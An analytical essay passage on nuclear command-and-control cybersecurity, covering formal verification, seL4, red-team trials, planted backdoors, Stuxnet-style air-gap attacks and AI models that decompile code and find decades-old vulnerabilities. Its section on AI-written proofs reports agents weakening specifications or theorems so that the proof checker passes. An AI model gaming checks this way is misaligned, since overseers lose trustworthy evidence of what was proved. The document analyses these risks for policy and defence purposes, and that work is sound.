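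Grosse thought these lessons had limited value for NC3, where "you don't get a second chance to clean up and try again". He wanted systems "many orders of magnitude smaller", whether measured by lines of code, number of authors, or dependence on outside software. The result would be closer to a Unix computer of the late 1970s than to a cloud service or a current Linux desktop. It would have no browser that runs scripts, no file formats that can contain programs, and no code that its owner had not deliberately installed. Grosse had heard that some well-built older NC3 systems were "at risk of modernization", but he wanted to replace the old hardware with modern chips running very little code.

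His main example was a hotline for national leaders to talk to one another and to their advisers, or to send orders to nuclear forces. He thought keeping messages secret and unaltered would be fairly easy, but hiding who was talking to whom and keeping the link working during a deliberate overload would be harder. He did not think the same could be done for sensors, or for the "data fusion" software that combines their readings into a picture of an attack, which he expected to stay complex. This is a large concession because the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 both arose in the warning system.

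Grosse also wanted rival governments to write and inspect the hotline's software together and to make everything public, including the circuit-board drawings. He reasoned that a leader who distrusts his own communications has an incentive to let commanders in the field decide whether to launch, which makes an accidental or rogue launch more likely. The United States would therefore benefit if its adversaries had systems that even American hackers could not break into. He suggested OpenBSD as a possible base. It is a free operating system known for careful security review, but AI has since found a flaw in it that had gone unnoticed for 27 years.

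### Proving a small program correct

Grosse called for better use of formal methods, the mathematical techniques behind formal verification. The imaginary message terminal can show how they work. Suppose each launch order carries a serial number and a 32-byte authentication tag, which the sender computes from the order and a secret key. A short routine determines whether the terminal accepts the order.

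The first task is to write a *specification*, an exact statement of what the routine should do. For every possible order *m* and tag *t*, the routine accepts if and only if:

- length(*m*) ≤ 200,
- *t* = TAG(key, *m*), and
- serial(*m*) > the last serial number accepted.

"Only if" covers the "never" half of the always/never requirement, and "if" covers the "always" half. Both are needed, because a routine that rejected every order would satisfy the "never" half but fail the "always" half.

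The program checks the order's length, rejects the order if it has more than 200 characters, and otherwise copies it into a space that holds 200. The proof is that copying starts only after the length check, so no character can land outside that space. This rules out the overlong-message attack for messages of any length.

The program then computes the correct tag and compares it with the received one, a byte at a time. The proof of this loop uses an *invariant*, a statement that stays true on every pass. Here the invariant is that after *i* bytes, the program has recorded "same so far" exactly when the first *i* bytes match. This is true at the start, when there is nothing to compare, and comparing one more byte keeps it true. It therefore holds after all 32 bytes, the whole tag. Finally, the program compares the serial numbers, and it accepts the order only if every check has succeeded.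 Both loops have a maximum number of passes, so the program always finishes.

A separate program, the proof checker, confirms that each step of the proof follows by the rules of logic. Testing could not provide the same assurance. Epifanovskaya (2022), in *When Software Bugs Go Nuclear*, gives the example of a program with four 32-bit inputs, which has 2<sup>128</sup> possible input combinations. Trying a thousand of them per second would take about 10<sup>28</sup> years. She wants the government to require formal methods for all software in nuclear weapons, because US rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of an accidental nuclear yield under routine conditions.

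The proof still assumes that nobody can compute a valid tag without the key, and that the key is secret. An intruder who controls a genuine command-post computer can use its key. The proof also assumes that the compiler correctly translates the program into the processor's instructions and that the chip has no faults. It doesn't guarantee that an order will reach the routine.

The specification could also be wrong. If its writer forgot the condition on serial numbers, the checker would approve a proof for a terminal that accepts yesterday's order. Gernot Heiser, a developer of the seL4 kernel, gives a simpler example in a blog post, *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025). If the specification for a sorting program requires only a sorted list of the right length, a program that ignores the values in its input and returns 0, 1, 2 and so on would satisfy it.

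### The seL4 kernel

A kernel is the part of an operating system that has full control of the hardware, so a flaw in it can compromise everything else. A microkernel such as seL4 contains only the functions that need this control. The developers' paper on their proof, *seL4*, gives the kernel's size as 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly language. The team wrote a specification of what the kernel does and a more detailed one of how it does it. They then proved that the C code follows the detailed specification, and that the detailed specification follows the first one. If the compiler, assembly code, start-up code and hardware work correctly, no input can crash the kernel or make it write outside its memory. In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues later described a proof that the compiled program matches the C code, which made it unnecessary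 to trust the compiler.

When the team checked the C code against the detailed specification, they found 160 bugs. Testing, early use and automated code analysis had caught only 16 of them.

The proof took about 20 person-years, of which 11 went into seL4 itself and the rest into research and reusable tools. Excluding one-off investments, the whole kernel cost less than $400 per line, two to three times as much as a similar unverified one, according to *verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016). Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, compares its costs with a rule of thumb of $1,000 per line for conventional high-level security certification. These are the developers' own figures, but they suggest that cost alone would not rule out a verified launch terminal.

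However, later changes could take a lot of work to verify. One change that affected less than 5 percent of the code took about a person-year to verify again. Larger systems are also disproportionately harder to verify. Heiser cites research from 2015 which found that proof length grows with the square of specification length, so a specification ten times as long would need about a hundred times as much proof. The evidence comes from few systems, but it supports Grosse's preference for very small ones.

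### Attacks on a helicopter

DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems program (HACMS) tried to protect much larger machines with a verified kernel. Its red team, professional testers who play the attacker, started with a hobby quadcopter and the Unmanned Little Bird, a full-size Boeing helicopter that can fly itself. Cofer, Gacek and colleagues report in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* that the team broke into the helicopter's original software within an hour.

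The engineers installed seL4 on the helicopter's mission computer, which communicates with the ground, and used it to divide the software into isolated compartments. One compartment held the camera's ordinary Linux software, and another ran the code that checks commands. They rewrote critical parts in Ivory, a memory-safe language, but did not try to prove all the helicopter's software correct. The flight computer kept an unverified commercial operating system, which outsiders could reach only through the mission computer. Boeing's own engineers did most of this work, according to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*.

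According to *HACMS*, DARPA's account of the program, the red team then had six weeks to attack the new version and failed, even with the source code and all the design documents. DARPA next gave the team control of the camera compartment, as if it had already broken in there, but the team could not get any further. In February 2017 the helicopter was attacked in flight, with a safety pilot on board, through rogue camera software and a virus on a USB stick inserted during maintenance. The attackers took over some subsystems but could not affect the flight's safety.

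This is the best public evidence that the approach could work for a launch terminal. Kathleen Fisher, who started the program, writes that the researchers proved, among other properties, that the vehicle would reject malformed or unauthenticated messages and would act on the authenticated ones it received (Fisher, in *Formal Methods at Scale*). Those two properties are close to the always/never requirement.

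The trials left out two of the biggest dangers for nuclear command, though. Cofer and colleagues assumed that attackers could always jam or flood the radio link, and that there was no straightforward defense against someone who had stolen an authorized operator's identity. Either could defeat a perfectly verified terminal. DARPA also exaggerates somewhat when it says the hackers were "mathematically guaranteed" to stay in the camera compartment. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* acknowledges that the tools did not yet prove the security of the system as a whole.

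### AI that writes proofs

Until recently, few organizations could devote 11 person-years to a proof covering fewer than 10,000 lines of code. AI has greatly reduced the effort required. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used AI agents to verify xv6, a teaching operating system with a kernel of 6,657 lines. The work took 102 days, including building their methods from scratch. The 1.6 million lines of proof cover the compiled program, so they do not depend on the compiler. Whenever the two researchers changed the code, an agent repaired the proofs within several hours.

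Grosse wanted a kernel that changed slowly enough for people to review it but quickly enough to patch, and he recognized the difficulty of doing both. AI could ease this problem if it can redo the proofs in an afternoon, because verification then need not delay a patch for long, although nuclear certification still might.

*SafeJIT* (Ebner, 2026) describes an even faster project. AI agents wrote a small JavaScript engine, a program that runs code from web pages, and proved that it cannot crash. They produced 6,500 lines of C and 485,000 lines of proof in four weeks. Ebner wrote about 180 prompts, 68 of which were some version of "Excellent work, please continue!"

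Agents can also handle proofs that take experts hours or days. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) removed the proofs of all 4,257 lemmas, or intermediate theorems, in the core of Iris, a widely used framework for verifying software. An agent proved all of them again in about 380 hours of model time, without expert help. Earlier systems had typically proved between 12 and 48 percent of easier collections.

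Writing code and proofs together for a whole project is harder. In *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026), the best agent completed 27 of 43 projects, and ten were not completed by any agent tested. But each attempt had a 90-minute limit, and stronger models have appeared since.

Knowing what the AI has proved remains difficult. Near the end of the xv6 project, the researchers discovered that their theorem about crash recovery was worthless because it assumed that the computer started with a fresh disk after every crash, instead of the disk as the crash had left it. An agent had recorded the problem in a long design document that nobody had read in full. Earlier, agents had sometimes changed a specification to make the proof easier. Kan and colleagues warn that an agent can satisfy the proof checker by weakening the theorem, so they used software to check for this.

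Ebner found two bugs that had survived because his model of the computer contained the same mistaken assumptions as the program. A different AI agent, asked to attack the safety claim, found both in minutes. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) concludes that AI has reduced the work needed to produce proofs but has not, by itself, reduced the work needed to establish that they can be trusted.

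Neither the xv6 theorem nor Ebner's would be enough for nuclear command. The first limits what the system may display but would allow it to display nothing. The second rules out crashes but not wrong answers. A launch terminal that silently discarded every genuine order could satisfy theorems like these. Its designers would also have to prove the "always" half, that genuine orders get through.

AI therefore removes most of the objection that proofs cost too much to write for programs of around 10,000 lines. People still have to decide what the system should do and check that the specification matches. This is easier when the specification is short, so small systems would still have an advantage even if proofs cost nothing. Cheap proofs might also help with Grosse's joint hotline, because rival governments could each check the proof with software they trusted. They would still need to confirm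 that the installed machines ran the verified program.

### What a very small system would give up

Grosse admitted that his machine could not run most existing software and that operators would need training because it would lack some familiar controls. Missile crews already train on unusual equipment, but a president who rarely practices might struggle more with an unfamiliar terminal when missiles are minutes away.

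HACMS offers engineers a way to keep more functions by putting complicated software in a sealed compartment and verifying only the barriers and the code that checks commands. This works less well for warning systems, because faulty data-fusion software could still show the president an attack that isn't happening, even if a barrier stops it from tampering with a launch order.

Suppliers would also be hard to find. Grosse saw no broad business case for such a system, because the market is small and the work is demanding. He hoped military engineers would join an open-source project instead. Governments that classify even their certification rules seem unlikely to publish the complete design of a launch terminal. Building secret parts on a public kernel looks more realistic, and Boeing's work with seL4 suggests that an ordinary defense contractor could do it.

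The pressure to add features may be the hardest problem. STRATCOM's plans for more connections, automation and AI mean more software to specify and check. Grosse quoted the computer scientist Tony Hoare, who said that simple design requires a willingness to compromise when goals conflict, and that "No committee will ever do this until it is too late." Some of the pressure comes from neighboring equipment. Epifanovskaya points out that nuclear bombs must exchange digital commands with aircraft such as the B-21, so the bombs' designers could not go back to analog signals.

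## The case for relying less on systems nobody can certify

James Gosler worked for decades at Sandia National Laboratories, which designs the non-nuclear parts of US nuclear weapons. He has said that since the 1980s nobody has been able to say a weapon component is free of vulnerabilities if it contains a microcontroller, a small computer on a single chip. His claim applies to old equipment as well as equipment still being designed. If he is right, governments need to limit the damage a flaw could do, because they can't be sure they have removed every flaw.

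Microcontrollers are hard to certify because they can do far more than their job requires. *The National Need for Software Understanding* (Ghormley, 2024), a talk by another Sandia scientist, gives the example of a car's door locks. The locks only have to open and close, but a simple custom circuit would be expensive, so carmakers use a chip that costs less than $2, has a complete processor and runs an operating system. Anyone certifying such a chip for a weapon would have to rule out everything else it might do.

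Gosler also tested whether experts could find a deliberately hidden flaw. In *This Is How They Tell Me the World Ends* (2021), a history of the trade in software flaws, the journalist Nicole Perlroth recounts that the NSA invited him to its headquarters in 1987 to teach its analysts about vulnerabilities. He hid malicious code in a program of only 3,000 lines, and none of the analysts found it. The seL4 kernel is almost three times as long. This is a journalist's retelling of one exercise, and the analysts lacked today's tools, so it is a poor guide to how often a modern review would fail. But it weakens the idea that a program is safe once it is short enough for people to read.

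Even so, Gosler continued to support inspections. Borja lists him as an author of two reports by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon. The first, in 2013, reported that nobody had yet done a full cyber inspection of the nuclear arsenal beyond the land-based missiles. The second, in 2017, called for a "cyber certification" program for nuclear forces to start immediately. The two positions are compatible if certification means showing that a system withstands serious attacks, not that it has no flaws.

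### Why reading and testing cannot settle the question

Programmers introduce most flaws by accident, but Anderson, Irvine and Schell discuss flaws that someone plants deliberately in *Subversion as a Threat in Information Warfare*. The hidden code does nothing until it receives a trigger that only the attacker knows. In the imaginary message terminal, a few extra lines might let the program work perfectly until a particular number arrived, then make it discard every launch order after that.

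Testers are very unlikely to find the trigger by chance. If it is a 128-bit number, it has as many possible values as Epifanovskaya's example had input combinations, so a clean result is almost no evidence about whether the hidden code exists. Testing works much better for ordinary faults. If the terminal handles *n* typical messages without an error, engineers can be about 95 percent confident that it fails on fewer than 3/*n* of such messages, but an attacker would not send a typical message. Ghormley contrasts software with objects that carry weight. A shelf that holds 50 pounds and 100 pounds will also hold 75, but a program that handles the inputs 2 and 4 correctly may still fail on 3.

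Reviewers who read the code can still miss a hidden function, because an attacker can tamper with the compiler so that the function appears in the finished program but not in the text they read. Anderson and colleagues describe a student project that hid a working example of such a function in the Linux operating system with eleven lines of code scattered over several places. In demonstrations in the early 1970s, one manufacturer could not find the planted code in its own system even after the testers told it that the code was there and how it worked.

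Other specialists are more hopeful. Wheeler (2020) examined programs that people had written to mislead reviewers and concluded that countering them was "not an impossible task". He thought a fairly small set of simple countermeasures could greatly reduce the risk. One of his examples is a 2003 attempt to subvert Linux in which the attacker typed one equals sign where the program needed two, which is easy to miss. A proof of the kind described in the previous section would cover every input, including a secret trigger, as long as the specification ruled out the hidden behavior and the proof extended to the compiled program. It would not address the chip or the large warning programs.

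Hidden code has already misled people who work on nuclear weapons. Symantec's *Fast16* describes a sabotage program, older than the Stuxnet attack on Iran's uranium centrifuges, that altered two commercial engineering programs as a computer loaded them. It tampered with simulations of high-explosive detonations, almost certainly to sabotage nuclear weapons research. According to Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*, the likely target was Iran, and the false data would have made engineers think tests had gone badly when they may not have. It is unclear whether the victims ever found the code. Fast16 attacked research computers, which are probably much easier to reach than a launch system, but it shows that a government was willing to spend years on such deception.

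The US government has the same problem with its own software. In *The National Need for Software Understanding*, Ghormley, Amon and colleagues (2025) call the risk from both legacy and purchased software "unmeasurable" and write that confidence in national security software is "largely based on unsubstantiated assumption, not on reliable, technical evidence". Their report followed a 2023 workshop whose five conveners included an official responsible for assurance across the nuclear weapons complex. Most of the experts there thought that software analysis tools could become 10 to 100 times better, and they blamed the lack of progress on poor coordination and low funding.

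### Deterrence as a bet

In a May 2026 article in *The Conversation*, Thomas Fraise, who studies nuclear politics, argued that nuclear deterrence is a bet that the software behind it has no undetected flaws. A government that relies on deterrence expects its weapons to work when the leader orders it and to stay idle at all other times. If nobody can show that the software is sound, the government does not know that they will. That uncertainty is harder to ignore now that AI models have found flaws that people had missed for decades.

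Deterrence can survive many software flaws. To exploit one, an attacker has to find it, reach the system and have a reason to act, and some flaws would cause only a nuisance. Hardened equipment and verified programs only make a serious failure less likely. A government can also limit the consequences by arranging its forces so that a flaw is less likely to end in a nuclear launch.

Weapon designers already do this with hardware. Sandia's engineers gave nuclear weapons "weak links", which are parts essential for arming. In an accident such as a fire, these parts are meant to fail early, disabling the weapon while the barriers that prevent detonation are still intact.

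### Waiting before a launch

Borja wants the United States to give up *launch on warning*, the option of firing missiles after sensors report an attack but before any warheads arrive. The option puts a heavy load on the warning system. The system's SBIRS satellites detect about 8,000 infrared events a year, of which only about 200 are missile launches. Ground crews have less than five minutes to decide whether to report an event to higher command. Test documents released in 2016 showed that the Pentagon had found cybersecurity problems in SBIRS and had never completed vulnerability assessments or penetration tests, in which friendly hackers try to break in.

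In the 1980 false alarm, bomber crews received orders to start their engines. Officers realized something was wrong because the number of incoming missiles on their screens changed erratically. A skilled attacker would presumably create a more believable false alarm. If the president launched missiles in response, nobody could call them back.

Without launch on warning, a false report from SBIRS could not by itself lead to a launch, although the system would have just as many flaws. The president would wait for evidence that nuclear weapons had exploded. During that wait, a real attack could destroy many of the 400 deployed ICBMs in their silos. Waiting also would not protect against a forged order or a fault inside the missile system.

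Borja discusses physical launch inhibitors as a response to those dangers. Maintenance crews already use extra pins or manual switches to prevent a launch while they work on a missile, and the Air Force could leave such devices in place every day. Experts she cites say that turning a key in a simple switch at each missile would prevent ignition. An intruder who controlled every computer in the launch center still could not turn the key.

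The existing practice of aiming ICBMs at the ocean in peacetime is meant to make an accidental launch less harmful, but it gives much weaker protection because crews can change the targets remotely. Borja quotes a source that calls the policy "little more than public relations".

Inhibitors greatly strengthen the "never" half of the always/never requirement, but they weaken the "always" half because a team would have to visit each missile to remove them. The silos are far apart and usually have nobody on site, so Borja estimates that removal would take minutes to hours, depending on how many people were available. Warheads from another country's ICBMs would arrive within half an hour. The teams would also need a genuine order to start work, so an attacker might try to delay that order instead of the launch order.

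*Arms Control Opportunities from Inherently Safe and Secure Nuclear Command, Control* (Forden, 2019) proposes a hardware change that would sacrifice less readiness. An intruder may be able to copy encryption keys stored in a computer's memory. Forden suggests equipping the weapon with a physical unclonable function, a device that uses tiny differences between chips to generate a unique key each time the weapon needs one. There would then be no stored key to steal, but the device would not help if the warning data were false.

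### Fail-safe reviews

A fail-safe review looks for dangers across the whole system, while the remedies discussed so far each deal with a particular one. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) defines it as a comprehensive, independent and regular review of how to keep nuclear weapons and related systems as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorized use. The organization, a nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear dangers, wants every nuclear-armed state to conduct such reviews.

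It argues that AI may undermine three assumptions behind older reviews: that systems mostly behave as their designers intended, that testers can adequately check them, and that human judgment remains central. Governments already use AI for intelligence analysis, targeting and decision support. A president could therefore make every launch decision personally and still depend on an AI system for information about what the enemy is doing, a dependence that a review limited to the launch network would miss.

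In 2018, the Nuclear Threat Initiative published a report on cyberattacks against nuclear weapons. Its scenarios included false signs of an attack during a crisis, broken communications between officials and their forces, and malicious code that reached a weapon through a supplier. These scenarios make a useful agenda for a review because they start from consequences. Reviewers can ask what would happen if the warning display were wrong without first discovering how someone might alter it.

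Reviews are cheap compared with new missiles, and they need not reduce readiness. But their value depends on the reviewers' independence and the government's willingness to act. When the Air Force lost contact with 50 missiles in 2010, it had failed to carry out some of the recommendations made after a 1998 fault. Secrecy would also make it hard for outsiders to tell whether a review had changed anything.

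### Would slower forces be safer?

Supporters of prompt launch answer that slower forces could invite the attack they are meant to deter. Borja acknowledges that a guarantee of retaliation is supposed to make striking first less attractive. If an enemy knew that pins held most American ICBMs in their silos for the first hour, it might see a chance to destroy them. In a crisis, sending teams to remove the pins could look like preparation for an attack, and the other side might hurry to do the same.

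Submarines at sea weaken this objection considerably for the United States, because an enemy that destroyed every silo would still face retaliation. The objection is stronger for a country whose forces are mostly on land. But if the United States relied less on silos, it would rely more on its communication links to submarines, and those links have flaws too.

Another reply is that uncertainty also burdens the attacker. Suppose an enemy thinks it has an 80 percent chance of blocking each of three independent routes for a launch order. Its chance of blocking all three is 0.8<sup>3</sup>, or about 51 percent, and failure could bring nuclear retaliation. The enemy also cannot rehearse on the real network without risking discovery, and a patch might suddenly ruin the plan. These risks are a good reason to doubt that a government would start a nuclear war relying on one exploit.

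Attackers' uncertainty about whether their plan will work is less reassuring when flaws are planted. As Anderson and colleagues point out, an attacker who relies on accidental flaws has to hope that a usable one exists, while someone who has planted a flaw can test it privately and choose when to activate it. This uncertainty also does not protect against accidents, or against someone who only wants to cause confusion in a crisis and does not need every part of the plan to work.

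The most important reply is that a system nobody can certify is not necessarily likely to fail. None of the vulnerabilities Borja discusses would give an outsider a complete plan for retargeting and launching an American ICBM. She credits secrecy and layered defenses for this, but warns that an insider's help would greatly lower the barriers. But Borja also notes that GAO later confirmed its 2018 review had included nuclear weapon systems, even though the published report named none. *Cyber Risk Across the U.S. Nuclear Enterprise* (2021) suggests that US nuclear forces may be far more vulnerable than policymakers realize, because nearly every part of managing them depends on information technology.

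None of this gives a probability of catastrophic failure. If the chance were one in a thousand per year, it would add up to about 5 percent over a 50-year service life. If it were one in a million, the total would be 0.005 percent. Public evidence is not enough to distinguish these cases, and the secret evidence may not be either. The one-in-a-billion limit that Epifanovskaya cites for an accidental nuclear yield applies to routine conditions and does not cover a clever opponent.

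Doubt can also do harm. Anderson and colleagues observe that an adversary can benefit from mere suspicion that it has tampered with a system. Forden quotes a Defense Science Board warning that cyberattacks could make the military doubt both its information and its control over its own forces. A president who stopped trusting the network might let commanders in the field decide whether to launch, which is the outcome Grosse feared. Relying less on a system therefore has to mean giving people more time and other sources of information.

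On the public evidence, ending launch on warning is easier to justify than locking every missile. False warnings have happened several times, while nobody has publicly shown how an outsider could launch an American missile. Either measure could lead to the loss of silo-based missiles in a surprise attack. But if a president only waits, the surviving missiles can still launch within minutes of an order, whereas locked missiles can't launch until a team drives to the silo.

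## Do isolation and obscurity still protect old systems from attackers with AI?

Isolation still gives old nuclear equipment a good deal of protection, because an AI model can't plug in a cable or carry a disk into a launch control center. But AI has made obscurity much less protective than it was even a year ago. The officers who said that age kept the missile force safe were relying on both.

### How malicious code crossed two air gaps

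In the fall of 2008, a worm that became known as agent.btz began spreading through US military networks, copying itself from one computer to another. William Lynn, then deputy defense secretary, later wrote that it got in when someone put an infected flash drive into a military laptop at a base in the Middle East (Shachtman, 2010, *Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack*). It then spread undetected on classified and unclassified systems. In a speech excerpted by CHDS, a homeland security center at the Naval Postgraduate School, Lynn said someone had used a thumb drive to move data from the unclassified network to the classified one. Until then, he said, "we did not think our classified networks could be penetrated."

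The worm was a variant of a three-year-old program that Symantec had rated a very low risk. The Pentagon could have stopped it from spreading by banning removable drives, as it later did for more than a year, or by turning off the Windows feature that runs programs on them automatically. Cleaning it up still took nearly 14 months. General Kevin Chilton, who led STRATCOM at the time, asked how many computers were on the network and could not get an answer in over a month. Without that count, a commander can't be sure that every computer is isolated.

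Lynn blamed a foreign intelligence service, but some of the people who cleaned up the worm doubted it. As Shachtman points out, the classified networks had only very limited connections to the public internet, so whoever controlled the worm would have struggled to send it commands or get data out. The isolation failed to keep the worm out, but it probably limited what anyone gained from it. Isolation therefore offers some protection against spies, but less against saboteurs, who don't need to get data out.

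Most experts believe that the United States and Israel built the sabotage program Stuxnet to damage the centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's uranium enrichment plant. According to *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013), the most detailed public analysis, its makers infected contractors' laptops and USB sticks, which were less protected than the plant, instead of attacking the plant's defenses directly. The contractors then carried the infected devices inside and connected them to critical systems.

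Accounts differ on how Stuxnet was first delivered, but in all of them someone with access to the site carried it in. In 2024, the Dutch newspaper *De Volkskrant* reported that an engineer recruited by Dutch intelligence may have brought it in on a water pump he installed. Langner objected that a water pump can't carry a copy of Stuxnet, according to SecurityWeek's *Dutch Engineer Used Water Pump to Get Billion-Dollar Stuxnet Malware*.

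Stuxnet did not need a connection to its makers once it was inside its target. In August 2010, Iran's telecommunications provider cut the link to the servers Stuxnet's makers used, and the program kept running. An earlier version raised the gas pressure inside the centrifuges while showing the operators recorded readings from normal operation. A later one made the centrifuges spin a third faster than normal for fifteen minutes, and a month later slowed them almost to a stop before speeding them up again.

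Langner harshly criticizes people who still recommend air gaps as a remedy, though he grants that separating networks is good in itself. The air gap at Natanz did make the attack much harder, because the attackers had to find the right contractors, build a program that could run without instructions, and test it thoroughly beforehand. One of *De Volkskrant*'s sources said a former CIA director had put the cost of developing Stuxnet at $1 billion to $2 billion, a figure that two security specialists doubted.

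Missile fields also have contractors and technicians, and according to Borja, the Air Force plans missile upgrades and tests weeks to months in advance. An attacker who had infected a technician's laptop could therefore count on it eventually reaching the equipment. But isolation can be more complete than an air gap. Borja reports that the president's authorization code allegedly exists only in physical form, in which case malicious code could not steal it.

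### Turning machine code back into readable logic

Programmers write source code, in which they name the parts of a program and add comments to explain them. Software then translates the source code into machine code, the numbers that a processor runs, and the names and comments disappear. Someone who has only the machine code must work backward to understand the program, which is called reverse engineering. Decompiling is reverse engineering that rebuilds source code.

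Suppose the imaginary message terminal uses the same processor as the Apple II, a home computer from 1977. Somewhere in its program are four bytes, written C9 C8 B0 05 in the notation that engineers use. An analyst could make sense of them as follows:

1. A tool called a disassembler looks up the bytes in a table of the processor's instructions. C9 compares a number with the next byte, C8, which stands for 200. B0 jumps ahead if the number is 200 or more, and 05 gives the distance.
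2. The analyst traces where the number comes from. An earlier part of the program adds one to it each time a character arrives, so it must be the length of the message.
3. The jump leads to a routine that throws the message away. The four bytes therefore mean "if the message has 200 or more characters, discard it."
4. The terminal is supposed to accept messages of up to 200 characters. The analyst has found a flaw, because a genuine order of exactly 200 characters would vanish.

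Software has automated the lookup for decades. Tracing numbers and guessing at their purpose took skilled people, because a real program contains thousands of these problems and solving one often depends on solving others. AI has made the tracing and guessing much easier.

Video games provide the best-documented example. On October 15, 2026, decomp.dev, a website where hobbyists shared tools for decompiling games, announced that it was closing. According to Koebler's *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (2026), the site's pseudonymous administrator wrote that decompiling a moderately sized game used to take several active contributors years, but that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had sped up the work so much that they had "broken" the community side of it. The administrator added that the models still needed guidance and people to review the code.

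The rebuilt programs can be very accurate. One developer used AI agents to rebuild a 2009 *Call of Duty* game, and 83 percent of its functions now match the original byte for byte, according to Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens*. (A token is a short piece of text that a model reads or writes.) TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (2026) also names Photoshop and bank mainframes as old software that AI is making easier to reverse-engineer. Having the original program helps a great deal, because an agent can translate its reconstruction back into machine code and immediately see where the two differ. An attacker would only need to understand the part of a program that contains a usable flaw, not rebuild the whole program.

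Newer models are also much better than their recent predecessors at reverse-engineering software without its source code. On SRE-Bench, which tests this skill, GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0 percent of the challenges on one attempt and 99.2 percent within four. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9 and 68.7 percent, according to OpenAI figures cited in *Frontier AI can now reverse-engineer software binaries* (Popular AI, 2026).

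Mark Russinovich, chief technology officer of Microsoft's Azure cloud business, tested AI on code closer in age to a 1970s launch network than the 2009 games are. He gave Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, the machine code of a utility he had written for the Apple II in May 1986. The model decompiled the code and found several flaws, according to a report from *The Register* quoted in Slashdot's *Claude AI Finds Bugs In Microsoft CTO's 40-Year-Old Apple II Code* (2026). In one case, when a user sent the program to a line that didn't exist, it continued from the wrong place instead of reporting an error. This hardly mattered on a home computer, but a message terminal that silently did the wrong thing could lose an order.

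The test was very easy. Readers of Slashdot pointed out that the program was only about 120 bytes long and that its processor is among the best documented ever made. One reader repeated the test with the same model, which missed the flaws Russinovich had reported and claimed to find another that could not have been real. *Reverse Engineering with Claude*, a hobbyist's account of rebuilding an Apple II game, reports that Claude likewise made things up wherever its information about the game had gaps. To remedy this, the hobbyist gave Claude the original game and a disassembler so that it could check its own work.

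SACCS, the launch network that used floppy disks, would have been easier to decompile than a modern game in some respects. Its programs were probably short, and they were written in assembly language, so a disassembler would recover something close to the original code without its names and comments. But SACCS ran on the IBM Series/1, which is much rarer than the Apple II, so a model would have been trained on fewer examples of its code. An attacker would probably want the manuals and a working machine, or software that imitates one, to catch the model's mistakes. Nobody appears to have published a test of how well models decompile Series/1 code. Still, a foreign intelligence service that once needed a team of specialists might now need only a few people to direct and check the models.

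### Flaws that people missed for decades

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release widely because of its skill at hacking. To test it, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, 2026) put a program and its source code on an isolated machine and asked the model to find a vulnerability. The model first ranked the program's files by how likely they were to contain one. Separate copies of the model then examined the files, ran the program to check whether suspected vulnerabilities were real, and wrote reports. A final copy removed the trivial findings.

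The oldest flaw it found was the 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, the operating system that Grosse suggested for a leaders' hotline. The flaw was in the code that keeps track of which parts of a transmission have arrived. One step in that code failed if two conditions were true at once. Ordinary numbers never made both true, but a number far outside the normal range did, and the computer crashed. An attacker could use this to crash the machine repeatedly over a network, which could delay an order if the machine were a launch terminal.

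Anthropic found the flaw by running its search of OpenBSD a thousand times, which cost less than $20,000 in total and also produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

Mythos also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used program for handling video. Researchers had tested FFmpeg for years by feeding it millions of randomly generated files, but neither they nor human reviewers had noticed the flaw. It was not critical, and Carlini and colleagues thought it would be hard to exploit. Earlier models had made similar discoveries. According to Anthropic, Opus 4.6 found serious flaws, some of them decades old, in heavily tested software. *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years* reports that Carlini also used the company's programming agent to find a 23-year-old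 flaw in Linux.

Mythos was much better than Opus 4.6 at building exploits. When Anthropic gave Opus 4.6 a set of flaws in the Firefox browser, it produced working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos did so 181 times. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Mythos's ability to combine partial exploits into complete attacks worried them most.

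All of these flaws were in software whose source code is public. The closest comparison to secret military software is Anthropic's work on commercial software whose source code it did not have. Mythos reconstructed plausible source code, searched it for flaws, and checked each one against the original program. It found flaws in closed-source browsers and operating systems, and others in smartphones' built-in software that gave full control of the phones. Anthropic withheld the details because the makers had not yet fixed the flaws.

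Carlini and colleagues distinguish defenses that are hard barriers from those that work mainly through friction, meaning that they make an attack tedious. They expect friction to protect much less against an attacker with AI, because models get through tedious work quickly. Unfamiliar processors and undocumented programs protect nuclear equipment almost entirely through friction. The absence of a network connection is a hard barrier, at least until someone connects a laptop to the equipment.

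Anthropic's control of Mythos could only delay the spread of these abilities. *Anthropic's Nuclear Bomb* (Krishnan, 2026) reports the company's estimate that others would match the model within six to 18 months. Six months later, hobbyists were decompiling games with a model that anyone could subscribe to. It would be unwise to assume that Russian or Chinese intelligence services have less capable models.

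### The test on classified systems

In June 2026, Senator Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, told a hearing that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours. He attributed this to General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the NSA and US Cyber Command. Later that month, an unnamed US official gave the Associated Press a more restrained account, which SecurityWeek published in *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says*. The official confirmed that intelligence agencies and Anthropic had tested the model on highly sensitive systems and that it had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

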